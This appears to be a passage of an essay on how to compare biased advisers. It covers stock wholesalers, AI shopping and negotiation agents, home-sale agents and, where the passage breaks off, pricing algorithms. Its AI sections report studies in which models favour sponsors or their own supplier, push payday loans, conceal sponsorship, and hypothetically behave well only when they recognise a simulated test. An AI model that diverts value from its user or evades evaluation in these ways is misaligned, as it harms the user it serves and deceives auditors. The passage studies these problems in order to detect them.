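*Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to about 150,000 trades and compared wholesalers used by the same broker. This largely removes the problem of different customers, and it also removes payment as an explanation, because a broker typically charges every wholesaler the same rate.

They measured cost as a ratio, which is 0 when a customer trades at the midpoint and 1 when she trades at the public quote. (It equals 1 minus twice the price improvement, so an improvement of 30% gives 0.4.) The gap between the cheapest and most expensive wholesaler ranged from 42% to 151% of the broker's average cost. The gaps persisted, so last month's prices were a good guide to this month's. Even so, four of the six brokers hardly changed where they sent orders, and among the four main wholesalers they tended to send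 more to the expensive ones. At Fidelity, Citadel was the most expensive of the four and received the most orders.

The researchers explain this with a model of two wholesalers, X and Y, that have the same cost $f$ of handling an order. X starts with a share $\sigma$ of the broker's orders. Moving a share $\Delta$ from one to the other costs the broker $s\Delta^2/2$ in effort and disruption. Each wholesaler then does best by charging

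$$p_X = f + \frac{s(1+\sigma)}{3}, \qquad p_Y = f + \frac{s(2-\sigma)}{3}.$$

If $s = 0.3$ and X starts with 60% of the orders, X charges 0.16 above cost and Y charges 0.14 above cost. The broker moves some orders to Y, but X keeps 53%, so the larger wholesaler is still the more expensive one. Comparing their prices reveals only the 0.02 difference, not the 0.14 above cost that both charge. They charge this without colluding, because each sets the price that suits it. If switching cost the broker nothing, both would charge $f$.

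Huang and colleagues simulated how much the brokers could save by sending all of each month's orders to the wholesaler that was cheapest the month before. This cut costs by 34% on average, ranging from 8% at Interactive Brokers Lite to 60% at TD Ameritrade. Choosing a wholesaler separately for each stock saved only 7%, partly because one month of trades in a single stock is a noisy predictor of the next month's.

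The 34% saving assumes that a wholesaler would offer the same prices after winning all the orders. The researchers admit that such large swings would be unrealistic, and brokers have good reasons to keep several wholesalers, including being able to continue comparing them. Still, brokers could have found this saving simply by comparing wholesalers and acting on the results.

### A new wholesaler at Robinhood

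Robinhood began sending orders to Jane Street in early 2022, and Jane Street's share of the researchers' Robinhood orders rose from 3% to 23%. Huang and colleagues compared the six weeks before 24 February with the seven weeks after.

| Wholesaler | Cost ratio before | Cost ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Virtu | 0.483 | 0.448 |
| Citadel | 0.536 | 0.398 |
| Two Sigma | 0.612 | 0.597 |
| G1X | 0.703 | 0.643 |
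| Jane Street | 0.238 | 0.391 |
| All orders | 0.548 | 0.470 |

They report that the incumbents' costs fell by 14% on average. That figure matches the fall for all orders, including those sent to Jane Street, but the simple average for the four incumbents is about 11%. Only the falls at Citadel and G1X were statistically significant.

This is the entrant test in practice. Before Jane Street arrived, the cheapest incumbent was Virtu at 0.483, so a comparison of incumbents would have suggested that Citadel was charging about 0.05 too much. Citadel then dropped to 0.398, well below any incumbent's earlier price. If nothing else had made trading cheaper, at least 0.085 of Citadel's earlier cost was an excess that no comparison among the incumbents could have shown. Jane Street's own opening price is a worse guide, because the researchers think it could not have sustained that price, and it soon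 charged about as much as the best of its rivals.

Market volatility after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 may have made trading look cheaper, though. Ernst, Malenko and colleagues (2024) found in *What Does Best Execution Look Like?* that the cost ratio tends to fall on volatile days, when public spreads widen. The before-and-after comparison has no control group to rule out this explanation. A market-wide cause would probably have affected the incumbents more evenly, but that is not conclusive. Huang and colleagues checked whether Robinhood had merely moved its worst-priced stocks to Jane Street and found no sign of it.

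Dyhrberg and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Jane Street's entry. Using the reports that wholesalers and exchanges must publish, they compared realised spreads, roughly what the wholesaler keeps after the price has moved, in the second and fourth quarters of 2021. By the fourth quarter, Jane Street had won a sizeable share of the whole market. With exchanges as a control group, they found no change for S&P 500 companies and an increase for smaller ones. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that the entry raised costs because the incumbents lost economies of scale. A wholesaler that receives 40% of orders can offset a purchase with a sale sooner than one that receives 10%, so it bears less risk.

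Huang and colleagues reply that the public reports average over all brokers, although Jane Street began handling different brokers' orders at different times between 2020 and 2022. The reports also leave out orders for fewer than 100 shares, which made up nearly all of the experiment. And averages can make a good wholesaler look bad if it attracts the most difficult orders. Dyhrberg and colleagues point out that Robinhood's filings show it using Jane Street from December 2021, before Jane Street received many of the experiment's orders. They regard the two results as complementary. Using records from three brokers that handle over half of the retail business, Ernst and colleagues found some evidence that costs fell after a large wholesaler entered in late 2021, including at the incumbent wholesalers.

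Entry probably lowered the cost of small orders at Robinhood, but the evidence doesn't show that it helped investors in general. The dispute also shows a weakness in the entrant test. A newcomer can make incumbents less efficient while forcing them to give up some of their excess, and if the two effects are similar in size, customers see no change.

### Good prices where someone is looking

Ernst and colleagues found that all three of their brokers rewarded cheaper wholesalers with more orders, which seems to contradict the sluggish routing in the experiment. Both findings can be right if brokers judge wholesalers mainly on larger orders and did not monitor the researchers' $100 trades. When one of the three brokers began paying special attention to small orders during the study, the cost ratio on those orders fell from over 0.8 to below 0.3, while large orders became more expensive. Wholesalers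 that had fallen far behind a competitor gave worse prices, but much less so near the end of the month, when the next review was close.

Huang and colleagues therefore worry that existing records may make wholesalers look better than they are, because wholesalers can tailor their prices to the narrow measures that brokers use. So the researchers made their own orders hard for wholesalers to single out for better treatment. They placed the type of order that small investors use most, for randomly chosen stocks at random times.

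Even then, the results held only for the kind of order Schwarz and colleagues had placed. When they bought fractions of a share, Fidelity's price improvement dropped from 35.8% of the spread to 13.9%, while Robinhood's rose from 26.8% to 43.6%. A customer who had chosen Fidelity over Robinhood for its prices on whole shares would have got less price improvement if she mostly bought fractions.

A user comparing AI agents should likewise give them real errands of the kinds she cares about, at unpredictable times, without telling them that a rival is doing the same job. Simultaneous tests will often be harder for her than for the professors, whose $100 orders were too small to affect the price. For example, two agents negotiating for the same flat would bid against each other. She could have them negotiate for two similar flats, but then one might do better only because its landlord was more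 reasonable.

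## AI agents trading the same goods in Anthropic's Project Deal

In Project Deal, a trial in December 2025, Anthropic ran the same market four times with the same people and belongings, so that differences between traders would not skew the comparison. It published the results in April 2026. Each of 69 employees in its San Francisco office got a Claude agent and $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices, and their answers went into their agent's instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform without consulting anyone.

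In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Anthropic honoured the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, and told participants which one after they had answered a survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned.

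In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when represented by Opus than when represented by Haiku. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer than a Haiku agent did. The median price was $12. If the two effects add up, a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer would get $5.13 less than an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer.

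The gap was much larger for some items. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and agreed to $35 after a buyer bargained. Anthropic warns that the average gaps may overstate the model's effect, because the agents chose whom to trade with and Opus may have found better opportunities.

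### A loss that users did not notice

Before the survey, Anthropic showed the participants their results from all four markets. The participants did not know that the markets used different models. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. This is weak evidence either way, because the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. Participants were also ranking whole bundles of goods, so someone might reasonably prefer getting a lamp she loves to saving a few dollars on one she doesn't.

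The fairness question didn't cover whether the agent could have done better, and $38 may seem a fair price for a broken bicycle. The loss became clear only when the researchers compared the prices of the same item across markets.

### Weak or disloyal

The prices don't show why Haiku did worse. An agent as skilled as Opus, but set up by its supplier to accept lower prices from favoured buyers, could have got the same $35 for the ruby and $38 for the bicycle. The $30 gap on the ruby could also have both causes, with, for example, $20 lost through lack of skill and $10 deliberately conceded to the buyer.

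Lack of skill is still the natural explanation here, because Haiku was the weaker model by design, and Anthropic supplied both models and had no obvious interest in which of its employees got a bargain. But someone comparing agents from two rival companies knows much less about how well each should have done.

General ability doesn't reliably predict how well a model negotiates. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Among models from the same company, the more capable one could still get a better deal. With GPT-5.2 as the seller, GPT-5.2 kept 37.9% of the joint gains as the buyer, while the weaker GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%.

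This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. When Qwen models negotiated with each other, the buyer got 70% on average, compared with 40% when both sides used OpenAI's models. A person who sold her car through Qwen might therefore do much worse than her neighbour and suspect the model of colluding with the buyer, when it simply bargains weakly as a seller.

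Instructions can also affect the outcome. In these negotiations, delay reduced the value of a deal, and Liang and Xu told each agent how patient to be. These patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. A fair comparison should at least give both agents the same instructions.

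An agent may also do badly because it doesn't know what its user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, agents traded books for employees after a five-minute chat with each employee. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users, and less because of how they traded.

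### Changing only the supplier's stake

A user could test whether an agent is weak or disloyal by giving it pairs of tasks that differ only in whether its supplier gains from the outcome. For example, the agent might book one trip where no airline pays its supplier a commission, and a similar trip where the more expensive airline does. A weak agent should do about equally badly on both, while a disloyal one should do worse on the second.

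In the earlier notation, let the superscript 0 mark tasks where the supplier has no stake and 1 those where it has one. If agent A diverts nothing on the first kind and luck evens out, then

$$v_A^0 - v_A^1 = (c_A^0 - c_A^1) + d_A .$$

If the tasks are equally hard, the bracketed term is zero and the difference equals the total that A diverts. That total includes shared diversion because the user is comparing A with itself.

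If the two sets of tasks are not equally hard, a second agent can help. Suppose A delivers 900 on the neutral tasks and 850 on the others, a drop of 50, while agent B, whose supplier has no stake in either set, delivers 940 and 920. B's drop of 20 suggests that the second set is harder. If it is harder by the same amount for A, then A has diverted the remaining 30. But if B's supplier earns the same commissions as A's, part of B's drop is also diversion, and subtracting it would again hide the diversion common to both agents.

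The user also has to know which deals pay the supplier, and comparing small payments with large ones is no substitute for a neutral task. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, varying the commission from 1% to 20% had no consistent effect on what the models recommended, and many of them favoured the sponsor whatever it paid.

*The Quiet Bundling*, a research post on the newsletter Free Systems, reports something close to a matched test. The researchers asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write programs that call on an AI model. When the agents could choose which company's model to use, Claude Code chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time.

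The researchers then ran Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside Claude Code, without the instructions and tools that Anthropic adds to it. The model alone chose Anthropic only 22% of the time. When the researchers described OpenAI's product as faster and better documented, Claude Code still chose Anthropic's in 88% of runs, compared with 16% for the model alone. The gap was similar when they asked for an AI judge for tasks such as contract arbitration and recommended a competitor. Claude Code appointed Claude 92% of the time, and the model alone did so 7% of the time.

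The model was the same in both cases, so its general ability can't explain the difference. But the test didn't measure whether users lost anything. Claude Code comes with guidance on using Anthropic's product, so it may write better programs with it than with a rival's. The two agents also showed no meaningful favouritism when they graded code that the researchers had labelled as one company's or the other's. A supplier's agent can therefore favour its own company in one kind of task but not in another.

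A model may favour its supplier even if nobody has told it to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that in word-association tasks, models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google's services when writing code, and suggests that Google may have trained it on many examples that use them. The harm to a user who would have been better off with another service is the same whether or not this was deliberate.

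### The same shelf for three suppliers' agents

Shopping agents are easier to compare than negotiators because several can see the same products without changing what the others see. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each. The table gives the estimated chance that an agent chooses a product after one change, if the chance was 10% before.

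| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Shop adds a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. They also disagreed about products. Claude chose one Fitbit from among eight fitness watches 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini each chose it about 25% of the time. A user who asked all three would notice such disagreements and could look more closely. But if a shop gave the badge and the top row to its most profitable product, she would get no such warning, because all three agents would tend to favour that product.

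None of the three suppliers had a stake in these choices, and some of the mistakes had no plausible commercial motive. For example, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. All three models have since been superseded, and the biases can change quickly. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top, so a comparison made before an update may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves afterwards.

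The models distrusted the "Sponsored" label in the mock shop, but in the flight test most models recommended the sponsored airline. This is probably because the label was a third party's advertisement, while in the flight test the company deploying the model asked it to favour the sponsors. An agent may therefore promote its own operator's partners even if it resists other companies' advertising.

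The effect of telling models to favor the user varied by supplier. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, frequently at rates above 90%. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended it much less often than before, even when told to serve only the company.

The ranking of suppliers also depended on the task. GPT-5.1 never recommended a sponsored study service to a student whose maths problem it could solve itself, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of its answers. But when someone in financial trouble asked for advice, GPT-5.1 often promoted a sponsored payday lender, which makes very high-cost, short-term loans, as did every other model in that test except Claude Opus 4.5, all at rates above 60%. Claude did so at most 1% of the time.

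Maier and colleagues repeated the payday-loan test and found that ten open-weight models promoted the lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200. Someone comparing agents built on those models would see nearly all of them advise considering a ruinous loan. Adding Claude would expose the problem. But when Claude brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked for, it failed to disclose the sponsorship about 98% of the time, compared with an average of 65% across all the models.

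*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for AI agents, found another shared weakness. Assistants overwhelmingly accepted the first proposal they received, and often chose the second or third only 0 to 7% of the time. (Errors that models share also matter when one model checks another's work.)

These tests measure what agents choose or recommend, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that this is not the same as what a person gains or loses. The flight test comes closer than most to measuring a person's gain or loss, because the two flights differed mainly in price.

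### When the deal happens only once

Comparing two agents is harder in a real negotiation than in a fixed-price purchase, because the first agent's attempt affects the second's. A landlord who has just rejected one agent's offer of $1,800 may suspect that the next agent is bidding for the same tenant. Once the tenant signs a lease, she can't find out what terms the other agent would have got.

Project Deal solved this by simulating the same negotiations in parallel, and Project Swap reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Anthropic could do this because it ran the agents on both sides, but a user can't rerun a negotiation with a real landlord. She could have an AI system play the landlord, but that would only show how well the agents bargain with that system. A disloyal agent that recognised the simulation could also behave perfectly in it, because a simulated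 landlord pays no commission.

A consumer organisation could test agents on real deals by randomly giving half of its volunteers agent A and half agent B, then comparing the average results. No negotiation would need to be repeated. If users chose their own agents, the comparison might reflect differences between the users, such as how much time they had to search. The organisation could also record which landlords pay commissions and check whether either agent gets worse deals from them.

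If savings have a standard deviation of $20 across users, each agent needs about 500 users for a $2.50 gap between agents to reach two standard errors. Project Deal needed far fewer people because it could compare the same items and the same people across markets.

Random assignment can also exaggerate the value of a better agent when users trade with each other. In Project Deal, Opus raised the price by $2.68 as a seller and lowered it by $2.45 as a buyer. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, these effects would nearly cancel, and the average price would rise by only 23 cents. Much of an Opus user's advantage in price came at the expense of people with Haiku. (Opus also closed more deals, which may have benefited both sides.)

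A single user can more easily ask both agents for advice and let only one of them act. Before signing anything, she might ask each for a shortlist of flats, a target rent and an opening offer. The comparison table that nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations in the test by Maier and colleagues works similarly, because the user sees the options before the agent recommends one. Asking both agents is most useful for facts she can check, such as the price of a flight. It is less useful for promises, because an agent can win the job by promising a lower rent than it is likely to get.

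*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a user's agent that collects recommendations from competing platforms. Each option has a true value between 0 and 1, which a platform can freely exaggerate. The user learns the true value only of the option she takes. If she keeps no record of past exaggeration, every platform can claim a value of 1, and none can win more of her business by claiming less. Her choice is then no better than random. With two options worth 0.8 and 0.4, she gets 0.6 on average, less than the 0.8 she would get by using only the first platform.

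She can protect herself by recording how far each platform's claims exceeded what she received, and discounting its next claim by that much. But she has to try a platform to learn how much it exaggerates. Suppose her usual platform offers 0.5, one rival offers 1, and 18 others offer nothing, but all 20 claim 1. Even if one trial reveals exactly what a platform offers, her average over the first ten purchases will be at most 0.15, because the untested platforms keep looking better than the ones she has already caught exaggerating. The number of purchases she needs before comparing platforms is sure to benefit her grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In a test based on Amazon data, such records helped correct for the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

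Someone who rents a flat every few years will never collect enough records of her own. In this model each user keeps a separate record, so no one learns faster when more users join. If agents exaggerate to everyone in much the same way, users could do better by pooling their records of what each agent promised and what it delivered.

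## Home-sale commissions in the United States

Most people sell a home too rarely to learn much about agents from their own experience. Americans have many agents to compare. In eastern Massachusetts, 35,129 agents worked from 8,888 offices between 1998 and 2011. Nearly all of them charged about the same commission, so asking several for their terms would have taught a seller little about how low a commission could go.

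### One commission for two agents

The seller traditionally paid the agents on both sides. Her listing agent charged a percentage of the sale price, usually 5 or 6%, and passed about half of it to the buyer's agent. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) gives the example of a $500,000 home with a 5% commission. Each side receives $12,500, of which the agent typically keeps $7,500 and her firm takes the rest. The listing agent posted the share offered to the buyer's agent in the Multiple Listing Service (MLS), a database in which agents advertise homes to one another. Buyers' agents could see this figure, but buyers could not.

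The seller agreed to the commission, so it isn't surplus diversion. The buyer was in a worse position because her agent's pay depended on which home she bought, and she didn't know how much it varied. An agent who steered her away from a suitable home because the commission was lower was diverting value from her.

The uniform rate began as an explicit rule. In 1913 the national association's first code of ethics required agents always to charge the regular commission set by their local board. Boston's usual rate was 2.5% in the 1920s, rose to 5% in 1940 and stayed there. Of the 653,475 listings that Barwick and colleagues studied, 59% offered the buyer's agent 2.5% and 31% offered 2%. The average offer fell from 2.49% in 1998 to 2.27% in 2005, while many new agents and firms entered, but had risen to 2.39% by 2011.

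Sellers did little to push the rate down. In surveys that Barwick and colleagues cite, 70% of sellers contacted only one agent, and 3% chose mainly on commission. Comparing more local agents would not have helped much. Sellers would have learned more by looking at the United Kingdom or the Netherlands, where commissions averaged less than 2%. However, British buyers usually have no agent of their own, so the American fee pays for more work.

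### Why cheap listings sold badly

Suppose a new firm charges sellers 4% and offers the buyer's agent 2%. On a $500,000 home, the agent would earn $10,000, compared with $12,500 on a similar home next door with a 2.5% commission. The agent therefore has a reason to engage in *steering*, by showing the home next door first or being less enthusiastic about the one with the lower commission.

Barwick and colleagues found that homes were 5 percentage points less likely to sell if the seller offered the buyer's agent a commission below 2.5%. The average chance of selling for comparable listings was 56%. The low-commission homes that did sell took about eight days (12%) longer and fetched about the same price.

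To check whether low-commission listings were simply worse homes, the researchers compared the same home when it was listed at different times with different commissions. They also compared homes that one agent had listed in the same year for nearly the same fee to herself, which should rule out the possibility that she worked less hard on the low-commission ones. To account for patient sellers, who might choose low commissions and hold out for a high price, they compared listings by the same seller and found that the penalty was just as large. Commissions were not assigned at random, so some hidden difference may remain. Still, the chance of a sale also rose with the commission among the higher offers, as one would expect if buyers' agents favored homes that paid them more.

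Firms that had often offered low commissions in the previous three years also had more trouble selling their current listings, which fits agents' accounts of retaliation against discounters. In a survey of 503 agents, half agreed that some brokers avoid competing on commission because they fear retaliation. New firms that started with low commissions were less likely to grow large than those that started with high ones. The entrant test would therefore have revealed little here, because incumbents had no need to match a newcomer that couldn't win much business.

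In the simplest model of tacit collusion, rivals punish a price cutter by cutting their own prices, which costs them money. A buyer's agent who steers clients away from listings that offer low commissions earns more by doing so. Steering can therefore keep commissions high even if no agent cares about the future or knows what the others are doing. Retaliation against firms with a history of discounting is closer to tacit collusion.

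The penalty can deter sellers even when it is smaller than the saving. On a home of average price, $479,000, the lower commission saved the seller $4,790. Counting repeat listings, homes with the lower commission took 20 days longer to sell. That delay costs about $1,400 if owning a home costs 5.3% of its price a year, as Barwick and colleagues assume. A patient seller might well save money overall. But one who needs the money for her next home may pay the usual rate to avoid the risk of a six-month wait, which would cost her about $12,700.

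An airline that refused to pay commissions to the suppliers of AI agents could similarly lose bookings through every agent that favoured airlines that pay.

### A new rule and the same commission

A rule of the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the agents' trade association, supported the arrangement by requiring listing agents to offer the buyer's agent some commission before advertising a home on an MLS run by the association's members. In October 2023 a federal jury in Missouri found that NAR and large brokerages had conspired to inflate commissions, and awarded home sellers almost $1.8 billion. In March 2024 NAR agreed to pay $418 million and change its rules. Since August 2024, agents may no longer advertise the buyer's agent's commission on the MLS, and buyers must sign an agreement on their agent's pay before touring homes with the agent. Sellers may still offer to cover the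 buyer's agent's pay.

Some studies had suggested that buyers' agents' commissions could fall by as much as half, according to The Real Deal (2025), a property magazine. In data from the brokerage Redfin, the average fell from 2.43% in the first quarter of 2024 to a low of 2.36% in the third, then returned to 2.43% by the second quarter of 2025. On a $400,000 home, that fall amounts to $280. The average was 2.42% in the next quarter, according to Real Estate News' *Why today’s market is driving up buyer agent commissions* (2025). In July 2026, Doyle (2026) also reported little change, in *Nearly Two Years After the NAR Settlement, Compensation Hasn’t Changed Much*.

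Axios' *Why broker fees have barely changed since the big settlement* (2025) quotes conflicting research by the trade publisher RISMedia, in which average commissions fell from 5.64% to 4.96% in the months after the change. These figures appear to be totals for both agents. If Redfin is right about the buyer's side, nearly all of the fall must have come from listing agents, whose fees the new rules did not directly address. Differences between the two samples seem at least as likely to explain the conflict.

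An average of the commissions agents receive may miss some savings because it leaves out buyers who have no agent. A study by Duarte and Zhang, described by RISMedia (2025), found that more buyers went without an agent, while commission rates and the use of discount brokers hardly changed. The researchers couldn't tell whether these buyers kept part of the saved commission or overpaid for their homes.

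The settlement has no clean control group, and Real Estate News attributes the recent rise to market conditions. But if the NAR rule had been the main thing keeping commissions high, they should have fallen further. Axios notes that people still buy and sell homes mostly as before, and that many sellers cover at least part of the buyer's agent's fee. A seller who expects other sellers to pay has reason to do the same, regardless of where the rules let her advertise the offer.

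### When a second adviser helps

A seller who doubts her agent's advice on price can ask a second agent. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses when this is worth doing. In the model, two experts advise a decision-maker in turn, and the second hears what the first said. Both experts know the facts but cannot prove what they know. Each wants a decision somewhat different from the one that is best for the decision-maker, who knows in which direction each expert is biased.

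Suppose first that a seller consults only one agent about a home that is equally likely to be worth anything from $400,000 to $500,000. The agent wants it priced $10,000 below its value so that it sells quickly. If the seller believed the agent's exact figure, the agent would report $10,000 less than the home's value. If the seller added $10,000 back, the agent would report $20,000 less. The seller can rely only on a vaguer report, such as whether the home is worth more or less than $470,000. She then asks $485,000 or $435,000, the middle of each range. If the home is worth exactly $470,000, both prices are $25,000 away from the $460,000 the agent wants, so the agent has no reason to lie about which range a home falls in.

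Krishna and Morgan prove that when both agents want a low price, the seller never does better by consulting both than by asking the less biased one alone. The second agent would object to the first agent's figure only if it were too low even for her.

Suppose instead that the second agent wants the price $10,000 too *high*, perhaps because she attracts clients with impressive asking prices. The seller could use the first agent's figure unless the second objects, and add $20,000 if she does. If the home is worth $410,000 and the first agent reports that honestly, the second agent is indifferent between accepting and objecting, because she wants $420,000 and both $410,000 and $430,000 are $10,000 away. If the first agent says $405,000 instead, the second objects and the price becomes $425,000. The first agent wanted $400,000, so she would have done better to report $410,000.

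This rule doesn't work for every home. If the home is worth $460,000, the first agent can say $430,000, knowing that the objection will bring the price to $450,000, the price she wants. Krishna and Morgan show that no two experts who each speak once can bring out the whole truth in every case. But consulting two with opposite biases is always better than consulting one, and letting them rebut each other can make full disclosure possible.

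The order of advice matters. In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) study experts who report at the same time. Full disclosure is then possible even if both experts are biased in the same direction. If two agents both want a low price, the seller believes the higher of their figures, so neither can lower the price alone. But an agent also risks nothing by understating, because the seller ignores the low figure if the other agent is honest, and both agents gain if the other understates too. A user should therefore ask her AI agents separately, but she can't count on that to overcome a bias they share.

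Real second opinions also correct honest mistakes, which the model rules out by assuming that both experts know everything.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found a way to get the whole truth from biased experts when a decision has more than one part. Suppose the best choice for a traveller is to spend $300 on a flight and $500 on a hotel. Agent X's supplier earns commission on both, so X is biased towards raising both amounts equally. Agent Y's supplier has a deal with an airline, so Y is biased towards moving money from the hotel to the flight.

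The traveller asks X only for the difference between the two amounts and Y only for the total. Once Y has fixed the total at $800, X can lie only by moving money between flight and hotel, which takes the plan further from what X wants. Once X has fixed the difference at $200, Y can only raise or lower both amounts together, which doesn't help Y either. Both do best by telling the truth, and the traveller works out $300 and $500. This works for biases of any size, but only if they point in different directions. If Y also wanted both amounts higher, the traveller couldn't trust either agent on the total.

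The method can also fail when the choices are limited. In an example from Ambrus and Takahashi, a policymaker divides a fixed budget with advice from one analyst who favours education and another who favours the military. She would take each figure from the analyst who has no bias about it. But a lie could make the two figures add up to more than the budget, and she wouldn't know who had lied. If the biases are large, she may be unable to respond without rewarding one of them for lying.

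People also find the method hard to use. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested it in a laboratory with two experts and two issues. When each expert was unbiased on one issue, just under a quarter of decision-makers' choices were exactly right, with 129,600 options to choose from, and many more were close. When both experts were biased on both issues, decision-makers could still have extracted the information, but they treated each issue separately and lost much of it. Software could do the arithmetic for a user of AI agents, provided she knew what each supplier stood to gain.

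### What agents got for their own homes

If all the available advisers are biased in the same direction, the seller needs a comparison from outside the group. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, used the homes that agents sold for themselves as that comparison.

An agent who keeps $7,500 from a $500,000 sale earns 1.5% of the price. If she could get $10,000 more by waiting for a better offer, her client would gain $9,500 after commission and she would gain $150. She may well prefer to recommend the first decent offer and move on to the next client. When she sells her own home, she keeps nearly all of the extra $10,000.

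Levitt and Syverson studied nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area, including more than 3,000 in which agents sold their own homes. After controlling for each home's location, features and listing language, they found that agents' homes sold for 3.7% more than their clients' and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. For a client whose home sold for $500,000, the gap is $18,500.

Comparing the prices two agents' clients received would not have revealed this shortfall. If both agents recommend selling too early, both clients get the same $500,000. When an agent's sale of her own home is compared with her sale of a client's, only her stake changes, as in the matched tasks described earlier. If the homes are equally good, the price difference is the whole shortfall, including the part common to all agents.

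But most of the $18,500 goes to the buyer. The agent loses about $280 in commission and saves herself some work. So the comparison measures what the client loses, which can be far more than the agent gains.

The main objection is that agents may buy better homes, or look after them better, in ways that listing data don't record. Levitt and Syverson found larger gaps where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients, which unrecorded quality would not obviously explain. Han and Hong (2014) cite a second study, by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas, that also found that agents' own homes sold later and for more.

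Agents might also be more patient than their clients, who may have a new job to start or another home to pay for. That probably explains only part of the gap. Barwick and colleagues cite evidence that sellers give up about 1% of the price to sell 18 days sooner. At that rate, 9.5 days would be worth about 0.5%.

It is harder to rule out that agents put more effort into selling their own homes. A client paying an ordinary commission may have no right to expect the agent to hold as many viewings or haggle as much as she would for her own home. Some of the 3.7% could then come from extra work that the agent never promised the client.

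### An AI supplier's own home

The closest equivalent for AI is how well a supplier's agent does when it acts for the supplier itself. The supplier might use its agent to book staff travel, buy insurance or negotiate office leases. If the agent regularly got better terms for the supplier than for customers with similar needs, that would be evidence of diversion, even if every rival did the same. The supplier could hide the difference only by accepting worse terms for itself, which would cost it money.

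The comparison would have the same weaknesses as the one for homes. A large company can get discounts that a single traveller can't, and it may give its own agent a better model or more computing time. Researchers could identify agents' homes from sales records, but an auditor would need the supplier to share its purchasing records.

Commissions can also hide an agent's bias from the auditor. Suppose one flight costs $400 and pays the supplier $40, while an equally good one costs $370 and pays nothing. A faithful agent would book the $370 flight for a customer, but a biased one would book the $400 flight to earn the commission. If the supplier also collects the commission on its own travel, the $400 flight costs it only $360, so the agent would book that flight for the supplier too. The auditor would see the same choice for both buyers and find nothing wrong. She would have to compare what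 each buyer paid after commissions, or use purchases on which the supplier earns none.

Users could also run an agent themselves, for example through a cooperative that takes no commissions. If it got better results than the commercial agents, the suppliers of those agents would need to explain why. If it did slightly worse, the commercial agents could still be diverting up to all of the extra value that their greater capability produces.

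A user-run agent would also need shops, landlords and other agents to deal with it fairly. Discount brokers in Massachusetts depended on buyers' agents, who earned more by taking their clients to other brokers' listings. If platforms gave a cooperative's agent worse prices or slower access because it paid them nothing, commercial agents would look more faithful to their users by comparison than they were.

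## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude in simulation

In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pricing software kept prices high without a trade association's rule or any communication. This matters for AI agents because a supplier could let software set how much value to divert, adjusting the amount by trial and error to earn the most. If its rivals did the same, the suppliers' software might learn either to compete for users or to avoid competing.

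### How the algorithms learn

The main experiment has two sellers, each of which chooses one of 15 prices in every period. A unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, and the 15 prices run from just below the first to just above the second. Seller 1's sales follow a standard formula called logit demand:

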